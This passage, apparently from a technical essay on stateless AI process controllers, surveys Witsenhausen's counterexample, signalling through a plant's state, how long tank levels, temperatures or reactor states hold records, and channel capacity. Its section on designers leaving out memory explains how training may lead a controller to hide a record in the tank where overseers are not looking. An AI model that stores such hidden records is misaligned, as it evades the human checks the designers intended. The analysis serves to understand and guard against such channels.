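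Later searches have improved on this only a little. Kron, Gattami and colleagues (2012) reached 0.16692462 in *Iterative Source–Channel Coding Approach to Witsenhausen's Counterexample*. doc.surf's encyclopedia article *Witsenhausen's counterexample* credits the best known results to a local search that Tseng and Tang proposed in 2017, but the figure is still about 0.167.

| Rules for $k = 0.2$, $\sigma = 5$ | Average cost |
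|---|---|
| Best linear rules | 0.96 |
| Witsenhausen's two values | 0.404 |
| Best rules known | about 0.167 |
| Second call also receives $x_0$ and $u_1$ | 0 |

The last row shows how much memory would help. If the second call had an exact note of what the first call read and did, it could do all the control work without penalty.

Witsenhausen's two-value rule passes on less information about the past than doing nothing. An untouched level gives the second call about 2.35 bits about $x_0$. The rule gives at most 1 bit, whether the tank started above or below 50%, though even that is enough to make the level a record. It passes on less because the second call needs only the present level, which the first call has made easy to recognise.

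### How often does this help?

*The Exact Boundary of Linear Optimality in Witsenhausen's Counterexample* (Lu and Li, 2026) shows exactly when linear rules are optimal. If $\sigma$ is at most 1/2, meaning the level varies at most half as much as the noise, they are optimal for every $k$. For larger $\sigma$, they are optimal only if $k$ is above a threshold, which rises towards 2 as $\sigma$ grows. At $\sigma = 5$ the threshold is about 1.98. The standard case has $k = 0.2$, far below this threshold, so a nonlinear first rule does better.

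The gain can be tiny near the boundary. Lu and Li searched numerically for a rule better than the linear one. They found one at only 39 of the 106 points they searched below the boundary, and at none of the 86 points above it.

They also proved that no finite formula made of polynomials, exponentials and logarithms can describe the optimal rule exactly, which explains why nobody has written it down. No such formula works because, below the boundary, the ratio of $x_1$ to $x_0$ never settles down as $x_0$ grows. The proof doesn't rule out simple rules that come very close.

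Leaving information in the plant can cut the total cost about a thousandfold when moving the plant is lightly penalized and its state varies widely. *The finite-dimensional Witsenhausen counterexample* (Grover, Park and Sahai, 2010) gives the example of $k = 0.01$ and $\sigma = 500$. The best linear rule has a cost close to 1, while moving the state to the nearest of a row of values 9.92 units apart has a cost of about 0.00089. The paper also proves that no rule can have a cost below about 0.00032 for this example. Its numerical results show that, across all values of $k$ and $\sigma$, using evenly spaced values gives a cost at most 8 times the paper's lower bound.

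Training might not find such rules. If the second rule multiplies its reading by a constant, the best first rule also multiplies by a constant, and vice versa. The linear rules with a cost of 0.96 are therefore person-by-person optimal, and a procedure that improved one rule at a time would never leave them. Training a single network changes both rules at once, so it might move away from the linear rules, but this isn't guaranteed. A network that did find a good stepped rule might well keep it. *Local Optimality of Almost Piecewise-Linear Quantizers for Witsenhausen's Problem* (2016) proves that certain rules with sloping steps are local minima, which small changes to both rules can't improve.

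If the readings show exactly everything that matters for the future, a static law can do as well as a controller with perfect memory. The buffer tank ordinarily gives little reason to leave information in the plant, because its gauge works as well at one call as at the next. Signalling through the plant becomes useful when an earlier call has information that a later one lacks, for example because a gauge has since become noisy or because an operator's instruction appeared in the readings only once.

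### Doyle's objection

After a symposium at MIT in November 2009, the control theorist John Doyle asked why two controllers that need to share information shouldn't be connected with a wire. Rotkowitz and Lall had shown that with an extremely fast, perfectly reliable channel of unlimited capacity, linear rules are optimal in Witsenhausen's problem and in many larger ones. Doyle argued that the problem may be hard only because it rules out the obvious solution of wiring the controllers together.

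In *Is Witsenhausen's counterexample a relevant toy?* (2010), Grover and Sahai replied that real channels are never perfect. Their companion paper, *Implicit and explicit communication in decentralized control* (2010), compared signalling through the plant with several ways of using a noisy external channel, with the same weights on effort and error. Signalling through the plant could outperform them by an arbitrarily large factor.

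A controller that acts on the tank has an advantage over a sender on a noisy wire because it can first move the level to a round number, which is much easier to recognise through noise. The sender has to describe the level as it is, including any decimals.

Grover and Sahai also worked out how to use both channels together. They colour the permitted levels alternately red and blue and send only the colour over the wire. The second controller reads a rough value of the level off its gauge and picks the nearest level of that colour. This is better than a linear scheme, which would send a rough value over the wire when the gauge already provides one. Levels of the same colour still have to be far apart, but neighbouring levels can be half as far apart as before. The first controller then moves the level about half as far, which cuts the control penalty to about a quarter.

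Doyle also objected to how the problem measures cost. Rotkowitz had shown that linear rules are optimal if the designer assumes nothing about the noise and minimises the worst possible ratio of errors to the disturbances that caused them. Grover and Sahai answered that engineers usually know roughly how large the noise is. Suppose the tank's gauge has a standard error of 1 point and is never wrong by more than 1.73 points. Permitted levels 3.46 points apart then can't be confused, and the first call never has to move the level by more than 1.73 points. With $k = 0.2$ the cost can't exceed 0.12, while the best linear rules still cost 0.96 at $\sigma = 5$.

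This seems to answer the second objection well. The first is more a disagreement about engineering, and its answer depends on what kind of channel is available.

### When designers leave out the channel on purpose

The program that calls an AI controller could easily provide a nearly perfect channel between calls by saving a few numbers and adding them to the next set of readings. The numbers would arrive on time, and their rounding errors would be negligible next to the noise of any gauge. Grover and Sahai's point about noisy channels therefore matters little here, and Doyle would be right that a saved note removes the need to signal through the tank.

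But suppose the designers deliberately left out that note, perhaps because they want every decision to depend only on readings that a person can check. Doyle's remedy is then unavailable, and the controller faces Witsenhausen's problem. In the standard case, the note would allow a cost of 0, while the best known rules without it achieve about 0.167. The controller has to signal through the plant to get even that low.

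Training that rewards only good control will favour a network that signals over one that doesn't, since 0.167 is much better than 0.96. Removing the software memory leaves the reward for remembering in place, and can create a reward for storing the record in the tank, where nobody may be looking for it. The meaning of each level also doesn't have to be arranged between the two calls in advance, because the same weights contain both rules.

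One response is to take Doyle's advice after all and give the controller a log that people can read. The log would have to contain what later calls need. Grover and Sahai report that for any external channel of finite capacity, there are cases where signalling through the plant still beats linear rules by an arbitrarily large factor. Those cases are too extreme to matter in a real tank if the log stores a few full-precision numbers, but they may matter if it allows one word per call.

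The designers could also accept worse control and penalise unnecessary moves. Raising $k$ above the threshold would do this in Witsenhausen's problem, but at $\sigma = 5$ that means multiplying $k^2$, the penalty weight on the first move, by about a hundred.

### Sending a target through the plant

In Witsenhausen's problem, it is hard even to say what the first controller should communicate, because it can change the message by moving the level. Chen and Gündüz (2026), in *The Control Plant as A Communication Channel*, study a case where the message is clear. Two controllers, a leader and a follower, have to bring a plant to a target state $x_*$, but only the leader knows the target. Both see the plant's state $x_t$ exactly at every step, and they have no other connection. The plant obeys

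$$x_{t+1} = A x_t + B_1 v_t + B_2 q_t + w_t$$

where $v_t$ is the leader's command, $q_t$ is the follower's and $w_t$ is random noise. The matrices describe how the plant changes by itself and how it responds to each controller. The cost adds up the squared distances from the target and the squared commands.

The follower can predict most of each new state. When the state arrives, the follower subtracts its prediction, which leaves the leader's unexpected push plus noise. The plant thus works like a noisy radio channel. In a 2025 paper, Chen and Gündüz gave a formula for this channel's capacity and showed that the best way to combine control with a separate message is to add an independent signal to the ordinary control command.

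Their scheme repeats the same steps:

1. Both controllers steer towards the follower's current estimate of the target, which starts at zero.
2. The leader adds a signal proportional to the error in that estimate.
3. The follower extracts the signal from the next state and corrects its estimate. The leader, which sees the same states, makes the same calculation and so knows how much error remains.

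The leader starts by steering towards an estimate it knows to be wrong. The follower can predict that part of the command and subtract it, which leaves a clean signal.

As the remaining error shrinks, the leader amplifies it, so that the signal stays strong enough to stand out from the noise. Let $\Sigma_t$ be the covariance matrix of the follower's error. Its trace, written $\mathrm{Tr}$, is the total variance of the error. If the leader can push the plant in every direction and the signal's power never falls below some fixed value $s > 0$, then

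$$\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_t) \le \frac{\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_0)}{(1 + s\psi)^t}$$

where $\psi$ measures how strongly the signal affects the plant compared with the noise. The bound falls to zero. In a plant with one variable, a signal as strong as the noise halves the variance at every step, so less than 0.1% of it is left after ten steps.

If the leader can push in only some directions, it sends different parts of the target in turn, and the error still falls to zero.

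The signal also disturbs the plant, so in practice the leader should let it fade. One of Chen and Gündüz's schedules multiplies the signal's power by 0.88 at each step. This breaks the theorem's condition, and a little error remains permanently. The schedule they optimised for cost reduces the follower's error more slowly than the 0.88 schedule, because learning the target sooner isn't worth the extra disturbance.

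Chen and Gündüz simulated two plants with four state variables each, averaging over 50 runs. In the first, the leader could reach the target alone, but the control cost was typically more than twice as high as when the follower also knew the target from the start. Signalling through the plant brought the cost close to that ideal. In the second plant, the leader could push in only two of the four directions and needed help. The two controllers never reached the target without communication, but with signalling the cost was again close to the ideal. Both plants had known equations and exact readings of the whole state, so the results show what is possible under good conditions.

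### What a stateless follower would lack

Witsenhausen's second controller can be stateless because it needs only one reading and a fixed rule, but Chen and Gündüz's follower needs memory. To extract the signal from $x_{t+1}$, it needs the previous state $x_t$ and the estimate it was using, because together they determine the predicted value of $x_{t+1}$. A stateless follower has only $x_{t+1}$ itself, and the same state can result from a strong signal after one history or no signal after another. It also can't store its estimate, so its corrections don't accumulate, and the proof that the error falls to zero no longer applies.

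The leader has the same problem, because it works out the follower's error from the history of states and has to remember the target. A stateless leader could send the target only while the target was still in its readings.

Spare plant variables could replace the missing memory, as they can for any controller with a fixed number of internal states. The follower can combine the previous state and its old estimate into one stored number for each component of the target. The simulated plants would need four extra variables for this, which both controllers would have to read accurately and the follower would have to rewrite at every step. Few real plants have four spare variables that can be used this way.

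A simpler method, which needs no extra variables, is for the leader to bring the plant to the target alone and for a stateless follower to then hold whatever state it finds, just as the tank's controller in the draining task commanded whatever position the valve reading showed. But the follower receives information about the target only after the leader has moved the plant most of the way there, so this method saves little of the cost that early help would have saved. It also doesn't work in a plant like the second one, where the leader can't reach the target alone.

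## Which plant variables can hold a record, and for how long?

A variable can hold a record only if the controller can change it, the readings show it, and the process can run with it at more than one value. In the buffer tank, the level meets these conditions best, since it can stand anywhere between 30% and 70%. The temperature can vary only a little. The controller can move and read the outlet valve, but a position that doesn't match the inflow eventually fills or drains the tank. The controller reads the inflow but can't change it. It changes the heater's power whenever it moves the temperature setpoint, but gets no reading of that power.

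### Tight temperatures and loose levels

A regulatory loop removes deviations from the setpoint, including any that an earlier command left behind. Suppose the water is 5 °C too warm and the loop counters the error with a gain of 4. The temperature then obeys

$$10\,\frac{dT}{dt} = -T - 4T$$

and its time constant falls from 10 minutes to 2. After ten minutes only 0.03 °C of the excess remains, compared with 1.8 °C without the loop.

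Engineers could treat the level the same way, but in a buffer tank this would defeat the purpose, because holding the level constant would force the outflow to copy every change in the inflow. The trade magazine Chemical Processing calls tight level control counterproductive in such a vessel and recommends the lowest gain that keeps the level from triggering an automatic shutdown. Engineers call this averaging level control. In *Mathematics of surge vessels and automatic averaging control*, Mason and Philbrick (1941) wrote that the aim is to keep an advantageous relationship between level and outflow, with neither held close to a fixed value. SA Instrumentation & Control gives the example of a blending tank whose level can vary harmlessly, while an unsteady outflow would make the product's consistency hard to control.

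Skogestad (2004), in *Control structure design for complete chemical plants*, says that levels in holding tanks typically have no steady-state effect, meaning that once the plant has settled, it runs equally well with the tank at 40% or 60%. The level still needs a controller, because otherwise the tank could overflow or run dry. One of Skogestad's examples, a distillation process with 11 adjustable variables, has four such levels.

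Letting a level vary can also save energy. In *A Non-linear PI Averaging Level Controller for Plantwide Systems*, Gupta and Kaistha simulated a plant that turns methanol into dimethyl ether. Their controller let levels move further after small disturbances. This made the flows steadier, so the plant could run closer to its purity and temperature limits. Its energy use was up to 8.25% lower than with ordinary proportional level control.

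But a level that floats doesn't necessarily keep a record. In *Improved PI control for a surge tank satisfying level constraints*, Reyes-Lúa, Backi and Skogestad simulated a small tank, 1 metre deep and 1 square metre in area. One of their proportional controllers lets out an extra 0.33 cubic metres a minute for each metre of extra level. Even with this deliberately weak response, the level has a time constant of only 3 minutes. Proportional control leaves an offset after the inflow changes, but the offset depends on the present inflow, so it holds no record of an earlier level.

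The preferred design adds integral action, which brings the level back to its setpoint. After half an hour, less than 3% of a displacement remains. Near the top and bottom of the tank, two other controllers take over with 20 times the gain, and the time constant there is only 9 seconds.

The running example has no separate level loop. The AI controller sets the outlet valve, so the controller's rule determines whether a displaced level returns.

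### Temperatures and other decaying variables

Some variables return to normal by themselves. Let $x$ be a temperature's deviation from normal, with no loop acting on it. If it shrinks at a rate proportional to its size, then

$$\tau\,\frac{dx}{dt} = -x, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{dx}{x} = -\frac{dt}{\tau}$$

Integrating both sides from a starting deviation $x_0$ gives

$$x(t) = x_0\,e^{-t/\tau}$$

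With $\tau = 10$ minutes, a deviation of 5 °C shrinks to $5e^{-6} \approx 0.012$ °C after an hour. A single reading from a thermometer with 0.1 °C of noise can't reveal a deviation that small. A controller with memory could average many readings to look for it, but a stateless controller has only the latest reading.

The deviation sinks to the size of the noise $n$ after a time

$$t^* = \tau \ln\frac{x_0}{n}$$

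which here is 39 minutes. A larger deviation hardly helps, because doubling it to 10 °C adds only 7 minutes. For the record to last a day, the starting deviation would have to exceed $10^{61}$ degrees. A longer time constant helps much more. In a large, well-insulated tank with a time constant of three days, the original 5 °C would stay readable for almost 12 days.

The noise in this formula should include the plant's ordinary variation as well as the thermometer's noise. If changes in the inflow regularly move the temperature by 0.5 °C, the controller can no longer distinguish the 5 °C deviation from this variation after 23 minutes.

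### Levels and stocks

A tank's level changes at a rate set by the difference between its inflow and outflow. For a tank of cross-section $a$,

$$a\,\frac{dh}{dt} = q_{\text{in}} - q_{\text{out}}$$

If neither flow depends on the level $h$, nothing pulls the level back after a change. If the controller lets in an extra 10 points of water today, the level will still be 10 points higher tomorrow than it would otherwise have been. The effects of later disturbances also persist, and they corrupt the record.

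Suppose the disturbances in each hour are independent of those in other hours and change the level with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. The level then follows a random walk. The hourly variances add, so after $t$ hours the drift has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{t}$ points. Suppose also that an earlier call left the level at either 40% or 60%, and a later call interprets any reading above 50% as 60%. That interpretation is wrong if the level has drifted more than 10 points toward the other value.

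| Time since the level was set | Spread | Chance of confusing 40% with 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 2.4 points | 0.002% |
| 1 day | 4.9 points | 2% |
| 3 days | 8.5 points | 12% |
| 1 week | 13 points | 22% |

Doubling the distance between the two levels would make the record last four times as long at the same risk. But the levels would then be at 30% and 70%, the edges of the slack, and about half the drifts would immediately take the level outside it.

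Assuming a random walk is also optimistic, because disturbances often push the same way for a long time. If the outflow is too small by 1 point of level per hour, the level rises 24 points in a day. Small tanks drift much faster. The tank that Reyes-Lúa and colleagues simulated normally passes half a cubic metre a minute. If its inflow exceeded its outflow by 1% of that, the level would rise from the middle to the upper safety limit in 80 minutes. A person or an automatic system has to correct this drift, and ordinary corrections also erase the record.

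Lukyanov's water integrator, a calculating machine from 1936, stored numbers as water levels. Platonova and Minina (2018), in *Lukyanov's Hydraulic Integrator and Moor's Hydrocal*, report that the Soviet engineer V. S. Lukyanov built it to study how temperature cracks concrete during the construction of railway bridge supports. The levels represented temperatures, and water flowed between vessels through tubes with adjustable resistance, much as heat flows through concrete. The machine went into series production in 1955.

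According to History-Computer, the operator filled the vessels to calculated levels and then opened all the valves at once. While the water flowed, the operator raised and lowered movable vessels to imitate changes in outside conditions. Closing the valves stopped the calculation, and the operator marked the new levels on graph paper.

How long a water level can hold a record depends heavily on what the vessel is connected to. When the valves were open, water flowed from higher levels to lower ones and the differences between connected vessels tended to disappear, but the levels did not change while the valves were closed.

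### Positions that stay put

The outlet valve holds its position between commands, but the AI controller sends a new command every minute. In the draining task, most of these commands repeat the valve reading. If each reading is off by a random 0.1 points and the motor follows exactly, these copying errors also accumulate as a random walk, and the valve's position has spread by 3.8 points after a day.

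A slightly sticky valve avoids this, although stickiness was a fault in the steam valve. If the motor ignores any move smaller than half a point, almost none of these errors will move the valve and change the record.

A valve can hold its position for months, but the process usually requires the controller to move it much sooner, which erases the record. Once the tank has drained to 40%, the controller has to move the valve to refill it, so this record lasts only as long as one draining.

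Objects that nobody needs to move can keep a record for longer. Hospitals use the positions of storage bins this way in two-bin stock control. Oracle's *Two Bin Replenishment* describes how staff take supplies from a front bin while a second bin holds a reserve. When the front bin runs out, a worker puts it on the top shelf. A clerk can then follow a fixed rule, ordering a refill whenever there is an empty bin on that shelf, without knowing who emptied it or when.

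The reserve has to last until the delivery arrives. In an example from AccountingTools' *Two-bin inventory control*, staff use 100 pairs of gloves a day and a delivery takes four days, so the reserve bin holds 400 pairs plus 200 for safety. Staff can see from the bins when to reorder, so the method needs no computer database.

An empty bin's signal to restock usually needs to last only a day or so. *Improvement Initiative to Ensure Quality Instrumentation in the OR* describes a hospital department that supplies individually packed surgical instruments. The department had no signal that an instrument needed replacing, so staff had to count the stock every day. After it introduced two bins, it restocked within 24 hours of getting an empty one back.

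A card among the supplies can do the same job. In *'Leanomics' in healthcare*, a hospital used about 50 bags of saline a week, and deliveries took two or three days. It kept 60 bags in stock, with a reorder card placed to show when 20 were left. The usual rule, 20% of the stock, would have put the card at 12 bags, which might have run out before the delivery came.

Someone also has to clear the signal. If the empty bin stayed on the shelf after the order went out, a clerk with no memory would order the same supplies again the next day. Likewise, if a record is meant to trigger a single action, the action itself must change the record, or a stateless controller will repeat it.

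### Reactors with two stable states

An exothermic reaction gives off heat, which usually speeds it up. In a stirred tank with cooling, this can produce two stable states under identical settings, because the reaction runs fast enough to keep a hot reactor hot but too slowly to warm a cold one. LearnChemE's *Multiple Steady States in CSTR with Heat Exchange*, a teaching simulation, shows that the state the reactor settles into can depend on how it starts up. That state may preserve information about the start-up long after the initial temperature and concentration have changed.

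Small disturbances don't add up here, because the reactor returns to the same state after each one. The record is lost only if disturbances happen to push it all the way across to the other state. We can picture each state as a valley in a landscape, with a hill between them. The landscape's height $V$ is called the potential, and its slope determines how strongly the system moves downhill. For a system with one variable, Kramers' formula gives the average time before noise carries it over the hill:

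$$\langle T \rangle = \frac{2\pi}{\sqrt{V''(x_s)\,|V''(x_u)|}}\;e^{\Delta V/D}$$

Here $x_s$ is the bottom of the valley, $x_u$ is the top of the hill, $\Delta V$ is the height difference between them, and $D$ measures the strength of the noise. The second derivatives $V''$ describe how sharply the landscape curves at the two points. The exponential usually matters most. It contributes a factor of about 22,000 when $\Delta V$ is 10 times $D$, and almost 500 million when $\Delta V$ is 20 times $D$.

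*Universality of noise-induced resilience restoration in spatially-extended ecological systems* (2020) checked the formula numerically for ecosystems that can switch between two states. *Kramers' law* (2011) reviews the mathematical proofs. One approach proves the exponential part for a broader class of systems but doesn't determine the factor in front of it.

Tronci, Grosso and colleagues applied this theory to a model reactor in *Stochastic dynamical nonlinear behavior analysis of a class of single-state CSTRs*. The reactor has two states even at constant temperature, because the reaction is fastest at a low reactant concentration and slows down at higher ones. At one setting, the concentration can settle at either about 68% or about 2% of its feed value.

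With the same noise, the high-concentration state was calculated to last $4.3 \times 10^8$ residence times at one setting and $8.4 \times 10^3$ at another. A residence time is the average time that material spends in the reactor. If it were 10 minutes, the state would last about 8,000 years at the first setting and 58 days at the second. The settings differ by less than 7%, but in the model the barrier to leaving the state falls from about 18 times the noise strength to 6.5 times.

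A record is durable only if both states last, because either might store it. In this model, the two valleys are equally deep at a third setting, where the barrier is about 31 times the noise strength and either state would last more than $10^{13}$ residence times.

A real reactor is unlikely to keep a record for that long, because the calculation assumes steady, gentle noise, and a single failure, such as a failed pump, can push a reactor out of its state. Good control may also remove the second state. Alvarez and Baratti (2023), in *On the closed-loop stochastic dynamics of two-state nonlinear exothermic CSTRs*, studied reactors that can have two stable states, or oscillate, without control. They derived a condition on the gains of an ordinary proportional-integral temperature controller under which the reactor has only one most probable state, at the intended operating point.

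Most such reactors also can't stay in the state where little reacts just to store information, because the plant needs their product.

### Pipelines

A pipeline can hold a record in the order of the batches moving through it. If an operator sends diesel and then petrol through the same pipe, they arrive in that order. A 500-kilometre pipeline flowing at 1.5 metres per second delivers a batch after nearly four days, and until then a controller that reads only the outlet can't tell what is coming. The delay depends on the flow, so stopping the pump keeps the batches where they are. Neighbouring batches mix at their boundary, so a very short batch may be unrecognisable on arrival.

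A record can also travel downstream when a controller removes it from a tank. After a surge raises the tank's level, the outflow must exceed the inflow for a time to bring the level back to its setpoint. Gupta and Kaistha point out that this bump in the flow grows as it passes through a series of units, and that a recycle loop can amplify it further. The first tank's level may look normal again while the effects of the surge are still moving through the plant.

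Plants with a recycle stream could in principle store a record as a pattern that keeps circulating. Some early computers stored data this way, as sound pulses in tubes of mercury, detecting each pulse at the far end and sending it in again. Reading a weakened or distorted record and writing a clean copy can also prolong records stored by other means.

### Refreshing a record

The tank's controller can keep the level at 40% or 60% indefinitely without remembering which one it chose. It only has to steer towards whichever is nearer:

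$$m(h) = \begin{cases} 60 & \text{if } h \ge 50 \\ 40 & \text{if } h < 50 \end{cases} \qquad\qquad q_{\text{out}} = q_{\text{in}} + \frac{h - m(h)}{\tau_r}$$

The flows are in points of level per hour, and $\tau_r$ is the time constant of the correction. The controller follows a static law: on each call it reads the level and the inflow, and sets the valve to give this outflow. If the level is 57%, the controller releases slightly less than the inflow until the level returns to 60%.

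This turns an accumulating variable into one with two stable states. The random walk's errors no longer pile up, because the controller removes them while they are still small. For the record to flip, disturbances have to carry the level 10 points against the correction. With a spread of $s$ points per square-root hour and a distance of $b$ points to the midpoint, the average time before a flip grows roughly as

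$$e^{\,b^2/(s^2\tau_r)}$$

Even a slow correction can preserve a record for years. With $s = 1$, $b = 10$ and $\tau_r = 10$ hours, the average time before a flip is about 30 years. Without any correction, reading the level would give the wrong answer 2% of the time after one day. Doubling $\tau_r$ to 20 hours cuts the average time before a flip to about seven months.

A designer may choose such a rule, but training could also produce one by accident. When a neural network maps readings to valve positions, the tank it controls may have several levels at which it can settle. The tank moves toward one of these levels from nearby states, so where it settles depends partly on where it was before.

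A variable that decays can also hold a record if the controller keeps refreshing it. The temperature loop removes deviations from its setpoint, but the AI controller chooses the setpoint. Suppose the controller requests 2 °C above the usual temperature whenever the water is more than 1 °C above usual, and requests the usual temperature otherwise. The loop then maintains the extra 2 °C instead of removing it. Tight regulation helps preserve this record because it keeps the temperature close to the requested value. The rule works only if the process can tolerate both temperatures.

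The controller can't correct a mistake this way once the level has crossed the midpoint. If a burst of inflow raises the level from 40% to 51%, the next call starts moving it to 60%, and later calls keep it there. A faulty reading can cause the same error if it lasts long enough for the controller to move the actual level past the midpoint.

The record also depends on the calls continuing. If the calls stop and the temperature loop returns to its usual setpoint, the extra 2 °C disappears within minutes. A record in the level lasts longer if the flows happen to balance, because the level then returns to an ordinary random walk.

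### What wipes records in practice

Operators move process variables for reasons unrelated to the controller's past. For example, Reyes-Lúa and colleagues mention that an operator may temporarily lower a tank's level to make room for a large inflow. This overwrites whatever the old level recorded, and the new level reflects the inflow the operator expected.

Other software also changes the plant. Skogestad describes a typical chemical plant as having layers of control that work at different speeds. Regulatory loops act within seconds and supervisory controllers within minutes. Above them, a local optimiser typically calculates new setpoints about once an hour, site-wide optimisation works over days, and scheduling works over weeks. If the optimiser chooses the setpoint for a liquid level, a record stored in that level may last only until the next calculation.

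A change of product can erase records more thoroughly, because operators often drain and flush tanks and pipes to keep the old product out of the new one. Temperatures and flow rates change as well. In a plant that makes a different product every week, few records in the material itself are likely to last more than a week.

A shutdown erases some records and preserves others. The buffer tank cools, and any record in its temperature disappears. But if the operators close the valves on both sides, the water level stays the same, as it did in Lukyanov's machine, and a record in the level may survive better than in normal operation. Valves with return springs move to a preset safe position when they lose power, while a motorised valve without a spring usually stays where it is. A reactor with two stable states goes cold, and the restart determines which state it reaches next.

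During maintenance, a technician may drain the tank or move a valve through its full range to test it. Recalibrating a sensor changes the reading but not the plant. If a corrected gauge shows 57% where it used to show 60%, the controller can still tell that level from 40%, but it could not read a record that depended on a 2-point difference.

When a record hardly fades, these interruptions limit how long it lasts. If events that erase a valve position occur at random, on average once every 30 days, the chance that the record survives for $t$ days is $e^{-t/30}$, which is 79% after a week and 5% after three months. The model reactor that could stay in one state for 8,000 years would keep its record for two years at most in a plant that shuts down for maintenance every two years.

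## How much information fits, and what does it cost the process?

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Identifying one of four equally likely possibilities takes two bits, and one of eight takes three. Mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another, can be a fraction of a bit. In the earlier example, where a level is left at 40% or 60%, a reader who judges a day later which it was is wrong 2% of the time, so the answer carries about 0.86 bits.

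How much information a reader can get from a plant depends on whether the reader keeps past readings. An observer who logs every reading can accumulate information over time. The *logged rate* is how fast that total can grow, in bits per step. A stateless controller has only the current readings, and the *recoverable amount* is how many bits about the past they contain. The recoverable amount can be close to zero even when the logged rate is high enough to be useful.

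### What an observer with a log can receive

Chen and Gündüz (2025), in *Implicit Communication in Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control Systems*, calculated the logged rate for a controller that regulates a plant and sends a message through it at the same time. For a plant with one variable,

$$x_{t+1} = A x_t + B u_t + w_t$$

Here $x_t$ is the deviation from the target at step $t$ and $u_t$ is the command. $A$ is the fraction of the deviation that remains after one step with no command, and $B$ is the effect of one unit of command. The disturbance $w_t$ is normally distributed with variance $\Psi_w$ and independent from step to step. The control cost is the long-run average of $Fx_t^2 + Gu_t^2$, where $F$ and $G$ are the weights on deviations and commands.

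The controller and the observer both measure $x_t$ exactly. The observer doesn't receive the commands, but it has the plant's equation and the control law, and it decodes the message from its complete log.

Let $J^*$ be the lowest possible control cost without a message, and $V$ the extra cost that the controller may cause by sending one. The capacity $C(V)$ is the highest rate at which a long message can get through with a negligible chance of error:

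$$C(V) = \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\!\left(1 + \frac{V}{J^* + B^{-2}G\,\Psi_w}\right)$$

Chen and Gündüz prove that no way of choosing the commands achieves a higher rate than the sum mentioned earlier, $u_t = -Kx_t + s_t$, where $K$ is the gain of the ordinary optimal control law and $s_t$ is the independent signal that encodes the message. They call this a separation principle because an engineer can design the controller and the code separately and then add their outputs.

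Like the follower in the leader-and-follower scheme, the observer subtracts the part of each new state that it can predict:

$$x_{t+1} - (A - BK)x_t = Bs_t + w_t$$

A signal with variance $\Phi$ carries $\tfrac12\log_2(1 + B^2\Phi/\Psi_w)$ bits per step. It also disturbs the plant, which raises the control cost by $(B^2J^*/\Psi_w + G)\,\Phi$. Setting this increase equal to $V$, solving for $\Phi$, and substituting the result into the bit rate gives the formula for $C(V)$.

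Now take $G = 0$ and $B = 1$, so that only deviations have a penalty. The formula becomes $\tfrac12\log_2(1 + V/J^*)$, which depends only on the percentage rise in cost. With one step a minute:

| Rise in control cost | Bits per step | Bits per day |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.0007 | 1 |
| 1% | 0.0072 | 10 |
| 10% | 0.069 | 99 |
| 100% | 0.5 | 720 |

The pushes that carry these messages can be very small. A signal with a tenth of the disturbance's standard deviation raises the cost by 1%. If the tank's controller held the level as close to 50% as it could against disturbances of 0.13 percentage points a minute, the signal would move the level by about 0.013 points a minute.

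But at 0.0072 bits per step, sending one bit takes at least 139 minutes, and the sender has to keep encoding the same message that whole time. A stateless controller can do this only if the message stays in its readings or is already in its weights.

### What one reading contains

In the same case, with $G = 0$ and $B = 1$, the optimal gain is $K = A$. Commands have no penalty, so the controller removes the entire deviation at every step. The old state then cancels out of the plant's equation:

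$$x_{t+1} = Ax_t - Ax_t + s_t + w_t = s_t + w_t$$

The new state contains only the latest signal and the latest disturbance. After a day at 1% extra cost, the observer's log contains about 10 bits of the message. A stateless reader called then gets 0.0072 bits about the signal sent one minute earlier and nothing about any earlier signal.

If commands do have a penalty, the optimal law removes only part of each deviation. With $A = B = F = 1$ and $G = 2$, for example, it removes half, so the state contains half of the previous signal, a quarter of the one before, and so on. The old disturbances fade at the same rate, so the signal-to-noise ratio stays the same. For any plant with one variable and independent signals, a single reading contains as much information about the entire past as a logging observer gains in one step.

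Even a tank level that nobody corrects can pass little information to a later call through small random changes. Suppose the controller gives the tank a random push every minute, as strong as the disturbance. A perfect log of the level gains half a bit of information about the pushes each minute, or 720 bits a day. A stateless reader at the end of the day sees only the sum of 1,440 pushes and 1,440 disturbances, which contains only half a bit about the pushes. To leave more information for a later call, the controller has to make one large change that lasts, such as moving the level to 60% and leaving it there.

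### Noisy measurements

Real gauges are noisy, which makes the logged rate harder to calculate. When the controller and the observer have separate noisy gauges, Chen and Gündüz give only a lower bound on the capacity. The separation principle also fails, because the control gain now affects how well each side can estimate the plant's state.

The problem is easier if both sides receive the same noisy measurements. For this case, Rips and Sabag (2025), in *Communication over LQG Control Systems*, derived an upper bound on the capacity as a convex optimisation problem, which standard software can solve efficiently. They proved that, under mild conditions, the bound equals the capacity for plants with one variable. For plants with several variables, they built control laws from the solution, and the rate of these laws matched the bound in every example they tried. Jahangiri and Talebi (2025),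 in *Integrated Control and Communication in LQG Systems*, then proved that the bound is exact for plants with any number of variables.

Jahangiri and Talebi also give an example of a plant with two variables, one of which grows by 40% per step if left alone. They found that the controller could send messages at a rate above zero while keeping the control cost arbitrarily close to its minimum. In Chen and Gündüz's formula, by contrast, the rate falls to zero as the extra control cost does.

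The controllers in these results have memory, however. Each keeps a running estimate of the plant's state, based on all its past commands and measurements. The observer can't fully reproduce this estimate because it doesn't know the commands, and the controller uses the difference to send information. In one of Rips and Sabag's examples, the best scheme puts the whole message into the first command and uses every later command to help the observer refine its estimate.

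*Information-Theoretic Meta Dynamic Programming for Signalling and Control of POMDPs* (Charalambous, Louka and Stavrou, 2026) extends the theory to plants that needn't be linear. The best sender for these plants keeps track of even more: the probability of each plant state given the sender's past commands and observations, and a probability distribution over such estimates. A stateless controller can't exceed any of these capacities and may fall well short of them.

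### What the tank's level can hold for a day

In Chen and Gündüz's model, only the control cost limits the signal. If the controller can push the plant in some direction without penalty, the capacity is infinite, because the pushes can be arbitrarily large. The buffer tank's level can move within its slack with almost no penalty, so the main limit on its signal is the tank's size rather than the control cost.

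Suppose the controller leaves the level somewhere between 30% and 70%, and a later call reads it after a day. Let $X$ be the deviation from 50%, which is at most 20 points either way. With the random-walk drift of the earlier example, independent and normally distributed disturbances add noise with a variance of 24 by then. Since $X^2$ is never more than 400, Shannon's formula for a channel with normally distributed noise gives

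$$I \le \tfrac12\log_2\!\left(1 + \frac{400}{24}\right) \approx 2.1 \text{ bits}$$

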